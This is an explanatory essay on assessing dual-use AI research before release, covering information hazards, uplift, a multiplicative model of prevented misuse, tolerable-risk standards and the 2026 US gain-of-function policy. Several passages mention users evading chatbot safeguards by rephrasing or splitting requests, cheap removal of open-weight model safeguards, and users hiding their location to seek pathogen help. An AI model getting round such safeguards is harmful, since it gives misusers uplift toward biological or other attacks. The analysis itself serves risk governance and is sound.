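# Pre-release risk assessment for dual-use AI research and whether it reduces misuse

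## Dual-use AI research and the purpose of assessing it before release

Dual-use research produces results that people can apply directly to both beneficial and harmful ends. In AI, these results may be a paper, a dataset, software or a trained model. A model that designs proteins can help a chemist develop a medicine or a toxin. A test of hacking skill can help a company find holes in its own network or help a thief choose the best tool for breaking in. A pre-release assessment is a written judgment of how someone could misuse the work and what to do about it. It aims to prevent harm that the release would otherwise make possible, without limiting beneficial uses too much.

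The practice came to AI from older fields. In biology, the usual reference is the US National Research Council's *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism* (2004), known as the Fink report, which proposed reviewing risky experiments before they were carried out and again before publication. Computer security supplied the custom of coordinated disclosure, in which whoever finds a flaw in a program tells its maker before telling the public. The AI debate took shape in 2018, when Miles Brundage and colleagues published a report on malicious uses of AI, and grew heated in 2019, when OpenAI held back the full version of its language model GPT-2. After two years of consultation, the Partnership on AI, which brings together companies, academics and civil-society groups, published *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021), a white paper on publication norms.

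These borrowed customs fit AI only loosely. Flawed software usually has an owner who can repair it. But realistic fake video exploits a weakness in human eyesight, as the Partnership on AI pointed out, so a researcher who learns to make such video has no obvious person to warn.

### The basic terms

Arms-control specialists use "dual use" for any civilian technology that also has military uses, which covers nearly all science. In 1943 a botany student, Arthur Galston, published a thesis on chemicals that hasten flowering, and military researchers later drew on it to develop the defoliant Agent Orange. Holtcamp (2012) says in *One Study, Two Paths* that it is unlikely anyone would have flagged the thesis as dual-use. The definition of dual-use research excludes cases like Galston's because it covers only work that could be directly misused. *KaliBench* (2026) does fall within it. This benchmark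 measures how well AI models operate the security tools in Kali Linux, an operating system built for testing network defences. Authorised testers and attackers both want a model that is good at this, and developers can use the benchmark's automatic scores as a training signal to improve the skill.

Misuse means deliberate harmful use, such as using an image generator to make sexual images of a real person without their consent. The term excludes accidents and cases where a model acts against its makers' intentions. The U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a draft set of voluntary guidelines for developers of large general-purpose models, makes the same distinction. The Partnership on AI's white paper also covers accidents and unintended consequences, so not all of its advice applies to misuse.

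Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, coined the term "information hazard" for a risk that arises from the spread of true information. He distinguished several kinds. Suppose someone discovers a wording that makes a chatbot ignore its safeguards. Publishing the exact wording creates a data hazard. Publishing only the news that such a wording exists creates an idea hazard, because a capable reader may then find it. An article that gathers and ranks ten such wordings creates an attention hazard, even though all ten were already public. A risk assessment can itself create an attention hazard, so the Partnership on AI raised the possibility of researchers giving their discussion of risks to a conference's reviewers without publishing it. But Bostrom also observed that clumsy attempts at suppression show an adversary where to look.

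Uplift is how much a release adds to what a misuser could already do by other means. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) uses the near-synonym "marginal risk" and describes uplift studies, which compare people attempting a task with an AI model to people attempting it with, say, only the internet. A chatbot that recites a laboratory procedure from a standard textbook gives almost no uplift, but one that works out why a novice's procedure keeps failing might give a good deal. Low uplift is a common argument for publishing. *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (2026), a study of how outsiders can manipulate AI search results, partly justifies its publication on the grounds that manipulators can already buy the know-how.

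Residual risk is the risk that remains after the chosen precautions are in place. For example, a developer may train a chatbot to refuse to help with crimes, but some users will still get help by rephrasing the request or splitting it into innocent-looking steps, as Bengio and colleagues describe. The risk from those users is the residual risk of releasing the chatbot with that precaution.

### What can be released, and what can be taken back

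An AI project usually produces several things that its makers can release separately. The table shows what each one gives the recipient and whether the makers can change their decision after releasing it.

| Released item | What the recipient gets | Can the maker withdraw it later? |
|---|---|---|
| Paper or talk | The idea, and as much of the method as the text gives | No, once people have read it |
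| Code | A working procedure for training or running a model | Only from the maker's own site; copies survive |
| Dataset | Material for training or testing other models | Only from the maker's own site; copies survive |
| Model weights | The model itself, to run and alter in private | No, once people have downloaded them |
| Access to a hosted model | Answers from a model on the maker's computers | Yes, apart from answers already given |

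Hosted access is the only release option in the table that a developer can meaningfully reverse, by limiting what users do, returning to an earlier version or switching the service off. Open weights, meaning model parameters that anyone may download, are at the other extreme, and *Beyond the Binary* (2026) describes them as having "no undo button". According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), the safeguards built into a released model are also relatively easy to remove, so a precaution that works on a hosted service may not work once the model has been downloaded.

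Publication can be delayed but not undone, which is a reason for researchers to wait when in doubt. Crootof (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence Research Needs Responsible Publication Norms*, accepts this asymmetry but warns against relying on it too heavily. Nobody can predict every misuse, so a strict rule of caution would hold back nearly all research, including work that defenders need. The asymmetry is a better argument for assessing research early than for any particular decision about release.

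### The steps of an assessment

In outline the work runs as follows.

1. Screen. Someone sorts projects quickly into those that need a full assessment and those that do not.
2. Estimate. For the projects that remain, the assessors work out who might misuse the work, by what route, and with how much uplift.
3. Choose the form of release: everything, some parts, a later date, a restricted audience, or nothing.
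4. Document the reasoning, the evidence and the decision.
5. Have it checked by people who did not do the work and do not gain from its release.
6. Follow up, by watching for misuse after release and revising the judgment when something turns up.

The U.S. AI Safety Institute describes a similar process with seven objectives: identify the misuse risk, plan for it, protect the model from theft, measure the risk, mitigate it, monitor for misuse, and disclose how this was done. To estimate the risk, it recommends a "threat profile" that names the misuser, the chain of tasks leading to the harm, the tasks the model would help with, and the harm itself. Assessors then judge likelihood and impact relative to the tools the misuser already has. Protection from theft is the only objective with no counterpart in the six steps, but it matters because withholding a model does little to prevent misuse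 if someone can steal the weights.

Much of the sequence is already in the Fink report. For screening, the National Academies committee named seven classes of "experiments of concern". They covered work that would:

- make a vaccine ineffective;
- confer resistance to useful drugs;
- make a microbe more virulent;
- make it spread more easily;
- change which species it infects;
- help it escape detection;
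- help turn it into a weapon.

A researcher would declare on an existing form whether a project fell into one of the classes. The institution's biosafety committee would weigh benefit against danger and pass hard cases to a national committee, from which they might go to the director of the National Institutes of Health. The committee that proposed this process also called for a national advisory board. The government created the board, which in 2011 had to advise on two papers about bird flu.

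At publication, by contrast, the committee wanted scientists and journals to make the decision, not the government. It argued that vague official categories of sensitive work would at that time do more damage, by discouraging biodefence research, than the occasional careless paper. It also held that scientists have a moral duty to avoid contributing to biological weapons, but that this duty requires only reasonable steps, because nobody can ensure that knowledge will never help an attacker.

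The Partnership on AI had less to build on. AI had no list of dangerous experiments and no biosafety committees. Its six recommendations therefore aim mostly at habits:

- Researchers should report more about their work, including its motivation, its possible consequences and the computing power it used.
- They should make discussion of consequences normal.
- Research leaders should review consequences earlier.
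- They should also commend people who find bad ones.
- Conferences should make the quality of that discussion part of peer review.
- They should send risky papers to a separate panel with different expertise.

According to the white paper, if a conference rejects papers based on how serious a risk their authors disclose, authors will learn to disclose less. Reviewers can reward a thorough search for risks, but deciding whether to release the work requires evidence beyond the authors' own list.

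Pre-release assessment can happen as late as just before release, but both documents recommend starting earlier. The Fink committee wanted research to be first reviewed before the experiment, because findings have often spread through talks and conversation by the time a manuscript exists. The AI Safety Institute recommends drawing up threat profiles before training the model.

### Four conditions for preventing harm

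An assessment prevents harm only if someone notices the hazard, the release changes as a result, the change hinders people who would misuse the work, and they cannot get an equivalent elsewhere.

Even experts can fail to notice that research could be misused. Australian researchers who hoped to make wild mice infertile added a gene for an immune-system signal to mousepox, a relative of smallpox. The altered virus killed 60 per cent of infected mice, including mice from a resistant strain, and it also killed vaccinated mice. The researchers asked colleagues whether to submit the paper, but the National Research Council found that the reviewers and editors of the *Journal of Virology*, which published it in 2001, had raised no concern about misuse. Holtcamp attributes this partly to the fact that neither the researchers nor the editors had access to classified information about the spread of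 smallpox.

Identifying a hazard doesn't help if the form of release is already fixed. The Partnership on AI described two ways this could happen. In one, a team decides to withhold its training data, and a conference that requires all data to be public rejects the paper. In the other, a team sees the danger halfway through a project whose funder has made open publication a condition of the grant.

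The change must also hinder someone who would otherwise misuse the research. In another of the Partnership's scenarios, an organisation misjudges which part of a system is dangerous and withholds the wrong one, and a student rebuilds the whole system from what was published. A change can also hinder misuse without preventing it. The Partnership seems right to have claimed only that restricted releases make misuse harder and less convenient, which reduces the number of people capable of it and gives more time to prepare.

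Finally, a misuser may switch to an equivalent tool or source, which is called substitution. For example, if a laboratory delays a system while it works on safeguards, a competitor may use the delay to launch a similar system without them. Substitution was also possible in the mousepox case. The National Research Council concluded that publishing the paper had been appropriate because the techniques were already abundant in the literature and defenders needed to know that such a virus could defeat a vaccine. If the council was right, a more alert reviewer would have noticed the risk but still had little to gain by withholding the paper.

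Because all four must hold, the chance of success is a product:

P(harm prevented) = P(noticed) × P(release changes) × P(change hinders) × P(no equivalent),

where each probability assumes that the earlier conditions have held. With an invented figure of 70 per cent for each, the result is about 24 per cent. The formula treats as yes-or-no what is often a matter of degree, and it takes for granted that someone was going to attempt the misuse at all. It does show why a strong performance at one link says little about the chain.

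### Documented, transparent, effective

Written statements about misuse are now routine in AI, largely because conferences attach checklists to papers. One standard item asks whether the paper describes safeguards for releasing data or models with a high risk of misuse. *KaliBench* answers "yes" and refers the reader to an ethical statement with several precautions. *Probe Before You Edit* (2026), which presents a method for AI agents that improve drug molecules, answers "no" because it discusses dual-use risks in an appendix but documents no specific safeguards for release. Even a "yes" confirms only that the paper describes safeguards. The guidance beside the question describes effective safeguards as difficult and calls for a good-faith effort.

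A well-written document does not by itself establish any of the four conditions. It can cover the familiar dangers of a field fluently and miss the one that this particular work creates. A list of withheld files does not show whether anyone ever meant to release them, unless the reader can compare it with the earlier plan. Somebody has to try to get around a restriction to learn whether it hinders people, and somebody has to search for an equivalent to learn whether one exists. A document can report the results of such tests, and even a поorly written report of them is stronger evidence than a well-written document without them.

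An assessment is documented if a record of it exists, transparent if others can read that record, and effective if it reduces harm. It can have some of these qualities without the others. A researcher who drops a dangerous file from a release may reduce harm without leaving a record. A developer may keep a full record but show it only to security officials, as the AI Safety Institute allows for sensitive details. The Institute's guidelines similarly separate the list of safeguards a developer has put in place from the evidence that they work.

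Transparency can make a safeguard less effective, since a precise account of it helps people who want to defeat it. Crootof suggests a compromise in which researchers disclose what a system can do and why they are withholding it, but don't release it. Outsiders can then judge whether the stated danger is real or a pretext for keeping a commercial secret.

Effectiveness is the hardest of the three to observe, because it depends on a comparison with what would have happened without the assessment. A year without known misuse after a release therefore proves little. *Beyond the Binary* notes that there had been no widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models as of February 2026, but says that this absence was not evidence of safety. Direct evidence is also limited. Bengio and colleagues report that developers differ widely in how much they disclose about their safeguards, and that little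 is known about how well those safeguards work across the range of real uses. An assessment that looks thorough may also do harm. The Partnership on AI warned of a "false sense of security": researchers and reviewers who believe they have dealt with every risk, but have missed a serious one, may be worse off than if they had known the question was still open.

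## Whether the risk of misuse can be removed entirely

Assessment can make misuse of a release less likely, but it almost never eliminates the risk for dual-use work. Some risk remains even if a laboratory publishes nothing. Assessors therefore have to decide how much remaining risk to accept, as engineers have long done with railways and chemical plants.

### Why some risk remains

The useful part of a project is often also the dangerous part. War on the Rocks' *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses* describes a small biotechnology company that wanted to carry restorative DNA into patients' brains, which could help people with conditions such as Huntington's disease. Its researchers used AI models to redesign a virus's protein coat so that it could cross from the blood into the brain. After months of work, they had a coat that delivered DNA to 94 per cent of the neurons in their mice's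 brains. The experiment was safe because the virus was harmless and could not copy itself, but someone could take similar steps to change which organ or species a dangerous virus infects. An assessor could advise the company to withhold the exact protein sequences, which would slow such a person down. Some risk would remain unless the company gave up the method, because the therapy depends on getting a virus into a new organ.

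The risk can also grow after the assessment, because assessors judge a dataset by what people can do with it at the time. A table showing how mutations affect a virus may be useful only to specialists when it is published, but useful to amateurs a few years later, once an AI agent can read it and plan experiments from it. Researchers at RAND, a US policy research organisation, have been exploring how far AI agents lower the expertise that dangerous biology requires, according to Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026). Assessors can allow for better tools, but they have to guess how much to allow.

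By the time better tools arrive, developers can't take a release back, which matters most for models with open weights. RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026) reports tests of several open-weight models nearly as capable as the leading ones. The researchers found it trivial and cheap to remove the safeguards that made the models refuse certain questions.

Even if a result is withheld, other people may reach it on their own. In the early 1970s, mathematicians at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, invented public-key cryptography, which lets strangers exchange secret messages without first sharing a key. GCHQ kept the invention secret until 1997, but American academics had independently found and published the same ideas by the end of the 1970s, so secrecy delayed their publication by a few years. The delay may be shorter in AI, since many groups work on the same problems with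 the same published tools.

Finally, assessors make mistakes in both directions. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 forecasters to predict the result of a randomised trial. The trial gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus, some with only the internet and some with AI models from mid-2025 as well. The median forecaster expected 27 per cent of the AI group to complete the three main tasks. Only 5.2 per cent did, compared with 6.6 per cent of the group without AI, and the difference was not statistically significant. The virologists were furthest off, with a median forecast of 40 per cent.

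An earlier panel made the opposite mistake. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, most participants thought AI would not match a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting experiments until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025. Experts therefore overrated how much AI would help at the laboratory bench and underrated how soon it would do well on a written test, so being more cautious in general would have corrected only one of these errors.

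For much AI research, the remaining risk is too small to be worth anyone's time. A researcher who can't guarantee that no one will misuse the work may still have good reason to publish it.

### Withholding everything

Even if a laboratory releases nothing about a dangerous project, its staff still have the results and can leak them or lose them to thieves. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, was a closely guarded military secret, but the physicist Klaus Fuchs still passed details of the bomb's design to the Soviet Union.

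Abandoning a project before it starts leaves nothing to leak, but it doesn't stop another group from getting the same result, perhaps with fewer precautions.

Secrecy also harms defenders, as the National Research Council recognised in the mousepox case. In software, a company can't repair a flaw it doesn't know about, while an attacker who finds the flaw independently may exploit it for years. If withholding a result harms defenders more than attackers, it increases the total risk.

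A laboratory can eliminate only the risk it would add itself, by never starting a project. The public would still face risks from what other groups do and from missing defences.

### The arithmetic of partial protection

Treating the four conditions for preventing harm as shares, instead of as yes-or-no events, gives an estimate of how much misuse an assessment system prevents:

share of misuse prevented = s × c × m × (1 − r)

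Here s is the share of hazards that assessors notice, c is the share of noticed hazards whose release changes, m is the share of misuse that the change blocks, and r is the share of blocked misusers who find a substitute.

In a hypothetical case with 1,000 attempts at misuse, assessors notice the hazards behind 600 (s = 0.6). Changes to the release come in time to affect 300 of these (c = 0.5) and block 210 (m = 0.7). Of the 210 blocked misusers, 84 find a substitute (r = 0.4), so the system prevents 126 attempts, or 12.6 per cent. The table compares this with other cases. All the figures are illustrative.

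| Case | s | c | m | r | Prevented | Remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middling at every link | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 12.6% | 87.4% |
| Middling, but assessors notice every hazard | 1 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 21% | 79% |
| Strong at every link | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 66% | 34% |
| Nothing released, with some leaks and rediscovery | 1 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.2 | 76% | 24% |
| Perfect at every link | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 100% | 0% |

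Assessment can prevent all misuse only if every link works every time, because the links' success rates multiply and their product can't exceed the lowest rate. Preventing even 99 per cent would be hard, since each of four equally reliable links would have to work about 99.75 per cent of the time.

Withholding everything scores better in the table than a strong assessment, but the formula leaves out the defences that people don't build because the research is withheld. With these figures, the advantage disappears if the missing defences make each remaining attack about 43 per cent more harmful (34.4 ÷ 24 ≈ 1.43).

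The formula also gives all misuse equal weight. Assessment prevents more harm than the percentage indicates if assessors are best at noticing the most severe hazards, and less if the misusers who find substitutes are also the most capable, which seems likely.

### What experts expect to remain

The Forecasting Research Institute's study, released in July 2025, estimates the risk that remains with safeguards in place. The institute recruited 46 experts in biology and biosecurity, 27 of whom reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology, and 22 "superforecasters", people with strong records in geopolitical forecasting tournaments. It asked both groups how likely it was that people would cause an epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000, and how their answers would change under various assumptions about large language models (LLMs), the technology behind chatbots.

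| Assumption | Median expert's forecast for 2028 | Roughly |
|---|---|---|
| None (the baseline) | 0.3% | 1 in 330 |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on the troubleshooting test | 1.5% | 1 in 67 |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% | 1 in 80 |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus, but safeguards are in place | 0.4% | 1 in 250 |

Under the safeguards in the last row, AI developers would keep the weights of their most advanced models private and protect the models against jailbreaks, tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards. Major economies would also require companies that sell synthetic DNA and RNA to screen their customers and orders.

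The experts judged that safeguards would undo about nine-tenths of the increase in risk that AI causes (0.85 of 0.95 percentage points). The total risk would still be 0.4 per cent a year, which is serious. If it stayed constant for ten years, the chance of at least one such epidemic would be about 4 per cent. Most of this risk existed before AI added to it, and no decision about an AI release can remove that part.

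These figures are opinions, and they vary so widely that the difference between 0.3 and 0.4 per cent means little. In the later survey by Parry and colleagues, which asked about a similar outbreak, a quarter of forecasters put the risk at 0.005 per cent or lower and another quarter at 1 per cent or higher, a 200-fold gap. After learning the results of the laboratory trial, the forecasters lowered their median from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent. The survey also counted accidental leaks as human-caused, so its figures overstate the risk from misuse alone.

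The figure of 0.4 per cent may be too optimistic for the present, because the experts were considering a scenario in which developers keep the most advanced models private. In RAND's tests, however, open-weight models performed about as well as leading models, and people could remove their safeguards cheaply.

### Tolerable risk

Safety engineers don't usually try to eliminate all risk. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes risk management as eliminating risk or reducing it "to an acceptable level". Under the international standards it draws on, an organisation first sets criteria for how much risk it will accept. It then identifies and analyses the risks, compares them with the criteria, and adds precautions until the remaining risk meets them. One of these standards, ISO/IEC Guide 51, defines risk by the probability and severity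 of harm. It treats a product as safe when the remaining risk is tolerable, meaning that society accepts it in that context.

A further test in British law requires risk to be "as low as reasonably practicable". It goes back to a 1949 court case about a miner killed when an underground roadway collapsed. An employer must take a precaution unless the money, time and trouble required are grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. The employer has to justify not taking further precautions, even when the risk is already fairly low.

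The test gives sensible results in easy AI cases. If a team preparing to release a protein-design model could remove data on dangerous viruses from the training set in a week, and doing so would barely affect the model's medical uses, the team should remove it. The team would not have to abandon the model to eliminate a tiny remaining risk.

Deliberate harm makes the test harder to apply. An engineer can estimate how often a valve fails from the records of thousands of valves, but past frequencies are a poor guide to misuse because attackers look for the least protected route and change their methods when a precaution stops them. Ziosi and colleagues find that frameworks for anticipating misuse of the most advanced AI systems are still immature, and that most organisations do not systematically list the ways someone could misuse their systems.

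A small risk of catastrophe can be acceptable by one safety standard and intolerable by another. Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, regards a yearly risk of death below one in a million for any individual as broadly acceptable. The forecast epidemic, with a 0.4 per cent yearly chance of killing at least 100,000 of the world's eight billion people, is well within that limit, because 100,000 deaths would put the average risk at about one in 20 million per person. But under the regulator's guideline for large accidents, a single industrial site is intolerable if the chance of an accident there killing 50 or more people exceeds one in 5,000 a year. The forecast epidemic is 20 times as likely as that and would kill at least 2,000 times as many people. The regulator designed neither standard for a worldwide hazard, though the guideline for large accidents seems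 closer to what people fear about pandemics.

Weighing costs against benefits is similarly difficult because the risk estimates are highly uncertain. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* estimates that if AI enabled another 10 per cent of science and engineering undergraduates to make a virus as complex as influenza, and a study of the practical side of an attack also gave worrying results, the yearly chance of a lone terrorist causing an epidemic might rise from 0.1 to 0.6 per cent, equivalent to about 10,000 expected deaths or $120 billion in damage a year. On those figures, even very expensive precautions would be reasonably practicable. If the true figure were a hundredth as large, many of the same precautions would look excessive.

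The publisher of open weights cannot add safeguards to copies that others have already downloaded, the way a factory owner can add a guard to a machine when new evidence shows that it is dangerous. The publisher's judgment about what risk is tolerable therefore has to cover future tools and misusers as well as current ones.

### Prohibit, manage or add layers

Some people think that no remaining risk is tolerable for the worst categories of research. Jay Bhattacharya, director of the US National Institutes of Health, made this case in July 2026, when the government stopped federal support for dangerous gain-of-function research, which can make pathogens more harmful or more contagious. According to the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the potential benefits of some research clearly don't outweigh the risks, and nobody should do such research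 "in any circumstance".

In *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, Wain-Hobson quotes an analogy from Bhattacharya's article in the *Wall Street Journal*. Before starting the first nuclear chain reaction in Chicago in 1942, the physicist Enrico Fermi calculated the chance that it would blow up the city, and he went ahead only after finding that the chance was zero. Wain-Hobson, a virologist who has long opposed dangerous gain-of-function (GOF) experiments, thinks the comparison is apt.

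The analogy works better for accidents than for misuse. Fermi could calculate how neutrons would behave in his reactor, but not what other people would later do with the knowledge of how to run a chain reaction. Bhattacharya's own position is also less absolute than the analogy suggests. In *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), he says that work with biological agents "can carry inherent risk" even with strong safeguards, and he asks scientists to weigh the benefits and risks of every experiment, including those outside the banned category.

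CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reports that the American Society for Microbiology argues the ban will make it harder to respond to outbreaks, because it ends several broadly defined kinds of research. The society's chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, would rather invest in the facilities and training needed to do the work safely. Wain-Hobson calls the society's objection "nonsense" because the prohibited categories largely come from the Fink report of 2004. That is a fair answer to the complaint that the categories are too broad or unfamiliar, but it doesn't show that the lost research would have been useless for defence.

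The case for prohibition is strongest for mirror life, organisms built from mirror images of the molecules in natural ones. Immune systems and most medicines might not work against mirror bacteria, which could spread through the environment and do irreversible harm. RAND's *Mirror Life* argues that once such an organism exists, the knowledge of how to make it could spread quickly and make containment impossible, so the only reliable defence is never to create one. Nobody has created one yet, and doing so would take major scientific advances. Prohibition would still work only if every capable group chose not to try.

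Few AI releases are like this. Protein-design models already exist in many copies and have large medical benefits, so banning new ones would prevent less misuse and sacrifice more medical benefit. The US government has not extended its ban to all AI-based biology. It will instead convene a group of agencies to monitor the field, according to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026).

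Steph Guerra, who leads RAND's work on AI and biology, prefers "managed access and not blanket prohibitions". She would define who counts as a legitimate user and give those people the most powerful tools and data. Human genome databases already restrict access in a similar way to protect privacy. Some people will still get access by lying about who they are. Anthropic has disclosed five cases, mentioned in War on the Rocks, in which users hid their countries while asking its model Claude for help enhancing pathogens or toxins.

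Guerra also wants several defences behind access control, because any one of them can fail. She was the lead author of *Building a Defense-in-Depth Biosecurity Strategy for the AI Era*, a report that RAND (2026) published in August. It concentrates on pandemics at least ten times as large as COVID-19 and proposes nine measures:

- three that restrict access to dangerous information and AI tools, including safeguards for open models;
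- one that expands the screening of orders and customers for biological materials;
- two that detect misuse, by monitoring how people use AI models and by sharing warning signs between companies and governments;
- three that deter attacks, through early warning, tracing an attack to its source and responding quickly to outbreaks.

An attack succeeds only if it gets past every layer of defence, so each extra layer can lower the risk, whereas an assessment fails if any one link in the formula breaks. Three independent layers that each stop 80 per cent of attempts would let through only 0.8 per cent (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). But if the same 20 per cent of attempts, made by well-funded attackers, can get past every layer, three layers stop no more attempts than one.

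RAND's strategy tries to deal with this with different measures for different attackers. A lone individual may give up if he can't get information or materials. According to the report's main findings in Homeland Security Newswire's *Building a Defense-in-Depth Biosecurity Strategy for the AI Era*, a state weapons programme may be immune to such controls, so the strategy aims to make an attack seem not worthwhile. Shared monitoring could also reveal someone who spreads harmless-looking questions across several AI models and orders materials from separate suppliers.

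RAND claims only that the nine measures together could meaningfully lower the risk, and several of them lose their effect if the United States acts alone. Most of the measures are also outside the control of the people who assess a single release. A team deciding whether to publish a protein-design model can restrict access to it, but can't make DNA suppliers screen their orders. Other defences can catch some of what the team's own precautions miss, but the team can rely on them only where they already work, and RAND expects some of them to take years to build.

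## Deciding which projects need a full assessment

Precautions only help with projects that someone has identified as risky. Most research doesn't need a full assessment, and few people have the expertise to do one, so institutions start with screening. A screening process's sensitivity is the share of hazardous projects it catches. An institution could reach 100 per cent sensitivity by flagging every project, but it would then have to assess them all.

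### Lists, consequences and declarations

The simplest screen is a list of dangerous subjects. Under a 2014 US policy on "dual use research of concern" (DURC), institutions checked whether a project involved both one of 15 listed pathogens and one of seven kinds of experiment (Gillum, Tran and colleagues, *Bridging biosafety and biosecurity gaps*, 2024). People applying such a list will usually agree and don't need much training. But a list covers only what its writers thought of. Mousepox was not among the 15 pathogens, so the policy would not have flagged the experiment that produced a mousepox virus deadly to vaccinated mice.

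Screeners can instead ask what a project might lead to, whatever organism or software it uses. This test could have caught the mousepox experiment only if someone had foreseen the result, and the researchers expected infertile mice. The test also takes more judgment, so two careful screeners may reach different answers.

Another option is to ask researchers to declare whether their own work is risky. This takes few resources, and researchers know their own projects best. But they also have the most to lose from declaring a risk, and may never have thought about how an attacker would use their results. They still need a standard to judge their work by, so in practice a declaration comes with a list or a test of consequences. The current US policy on biology pairs the declaration with a test of consequences.

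### The US policy of July 2026

The U.S. government policy of 20 July 2026 replaced the DURC rules, including a 2024 revision. Cobb (2026), in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, describes the change as a shift in focus from a limited list of pathogens to the potential consequences of research. The policy applies to any microbe, toxin or infectious material that can harm people, animals or plants, or damage things such as food and water.

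It bans federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function (DGOF) research. Research with a biological agent is DGOF if it could have "significant negative societal consequences" and it seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving at least one of seven outcomes:

- making the agent more harmful, which includes creating mirror organisms;
- disrupting immunity to the agent or the effectiveness of a vaccine against it;
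- making the agent resistant to useful drugs or other treatments, or harder to detect;
- making it more stable, more transmissible or easier to disperse;
- changing which species or tissues it infects;
- making a human, animal or plant population more susceptible to it;
- creating or recreating an eradicated or extinct agent.

The last two outcomes were not among the Fink report's seven experiments of concern. The policy also counts an information hazard as a possible societal consequence, so a dangerous method could apparently qualify even if no microbe left the laboratory.

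A wider class, "potential DGOF", covers research that could lead to one of these outcomes and to serious consequences. Agencies can fund it only after a review to make sure that it isn't DGOF. Under the policy, research has the potential for an outcome if experts would expect it with "a non-trivial likelihood", which excludes results that are possible but highly unlikely. The difference between a non-trivial likelihood and a substantial risk therefore decides whether a project is reviewed or loses its funding, but the policy doesn't quantify either.

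For a new project, the process runs as follows.

1. Before applying for federal money, the lead researcher decides whether the project is DGOF or potential DGOF and attests to the answer in writing. An official at the institution certifies the application.
2. If the project may fall into either class, the researcher prepares an initial analysis of risks and benefits with the institutional review entity, a committee of at least five people with relevant expertise and no conflicts of interest.
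3. The funding agency checks the attestations for proposals it is considering and looks for risky projects that researchers and institutions have missed.
4. If the agency is considering a potential DGOF project, the researcher and the committee write a full assessment and a plan for mitigating the risk. The plan has to change the experiments so that they can't become DGOF research.
5. A single independent review body, serving all the agencies, recommends whether to fund the project. It should normally take no more than 90 days, or 30 for urgent cases.
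6. Once the work is under way, the committee reviews it at least once a year. If it may have become DGOF, the researcher must stop immediately and report it within 24 hours.

The independent body will include specialists in fields from microbiology to cybersecurity and law enforcement. It must name its members and publish an annual report on its recommendations. It may also audit a random sample of up to 25 per cent of each year's negative attestations, in which researchers state that their work is neither DGOF nor potential DGOF.

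Researchers and institutions that break the rules can lose current funding and become ineligible for federal life-science money for up to five years. Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* also lists possible liability under the False Claims Act, which penalises false claims for government money. The penalties can apply to people who fail to recognise DGOF research as well as those who lie about it.

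These rules give researchers reasons to answer both "yes" and "no". A "yes" means paperwork, delay and perhaps a refusal, but a wrong "no" could end a career. A cautious researcher may flag a harmless project, since the policy sets no penalty for that. Someone who has never thought about misuse will answer "no" in good faith, and the threat of a penalty will help only if it makes them look harder.

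### What the policy leaves out

The policy prohibits purely computational research only if it involves an "entity of concern", meaning a country, foreign institution or foreign person that the government considers a security concern. This holds even for software that designs new biological agents. The policy applies once a proposal includes plans to produce a designed agent or to modify an agent to match a design.

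Suppose a university group trains a model to redesign the protein coats of viruses and publishes the weights. The policy's definition of life-science research includes bioinformatics, so the group would apparently have to file an attestation with its grant application. But it plans no work with a biological agent, so it could truthfully answer "no". If another group later applied for a federal grant to build one of the designs, the policy would cover that application. A company with no federal funding could build the same design without review, because the policy only encourages such companies to adopt similar procedures.

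The policy screens for danger in laboratory work, but the irreversible step in AI research may come earlier, when a developer publishes a model. Nextgov describes the planned interagency group on AI and biology as an oversight body, but the policy gives it no role in reviewing individual projects. The policy also does not cover AI work outside biology, such as hacking tools and image generators.

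Even within biology, the new system had produced little by late November. Counting from the policy's date, the review body was due by 18 October and agencies' guidance by 17 November. Institutions have until 16 January 2027 to set up their committees. In July, NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) announced that work already identified as potential DGOF would stay paused until the agency set its own requirements. A week after the November deadline, Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a list of regulatory changes for researchers, still described that work as paused and told institutions to keep watching for guidance.

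How strict the policy is in practice depends heavily on that guidance. Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist who has called for stricter controls, says the policy could be implemented in ways that range "from too permissive to too restrictive", according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*.

### Declarations at AI conferences

AI researchers are more likely to encounter a declaration as a conference checklist. *KaliBench* and *Probe Before You Edit* answered the question about safeguards against misuse from the checklist used by NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences. Authors can answer "yes", "no" or "N/A", where "N/A" means that the paper poses no such risk.

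The question therefore combines screening with a report on precautions, which makes the answers hard to interpret. A "no" may come from authors who noticed a possible hazard, as it did with *Probe Before You Edit*. An author who answers "N/A" has screened the paper out. That is surely correct for most papers, but some authors may have missed the danger. A team with a model that predicts which mutations let a virus escape antibodies might think of it only as a tool for designing vaccines. The question's examples are language models, image generators and scraped datasets, which wouldn't prompt a biologist to reconsider.

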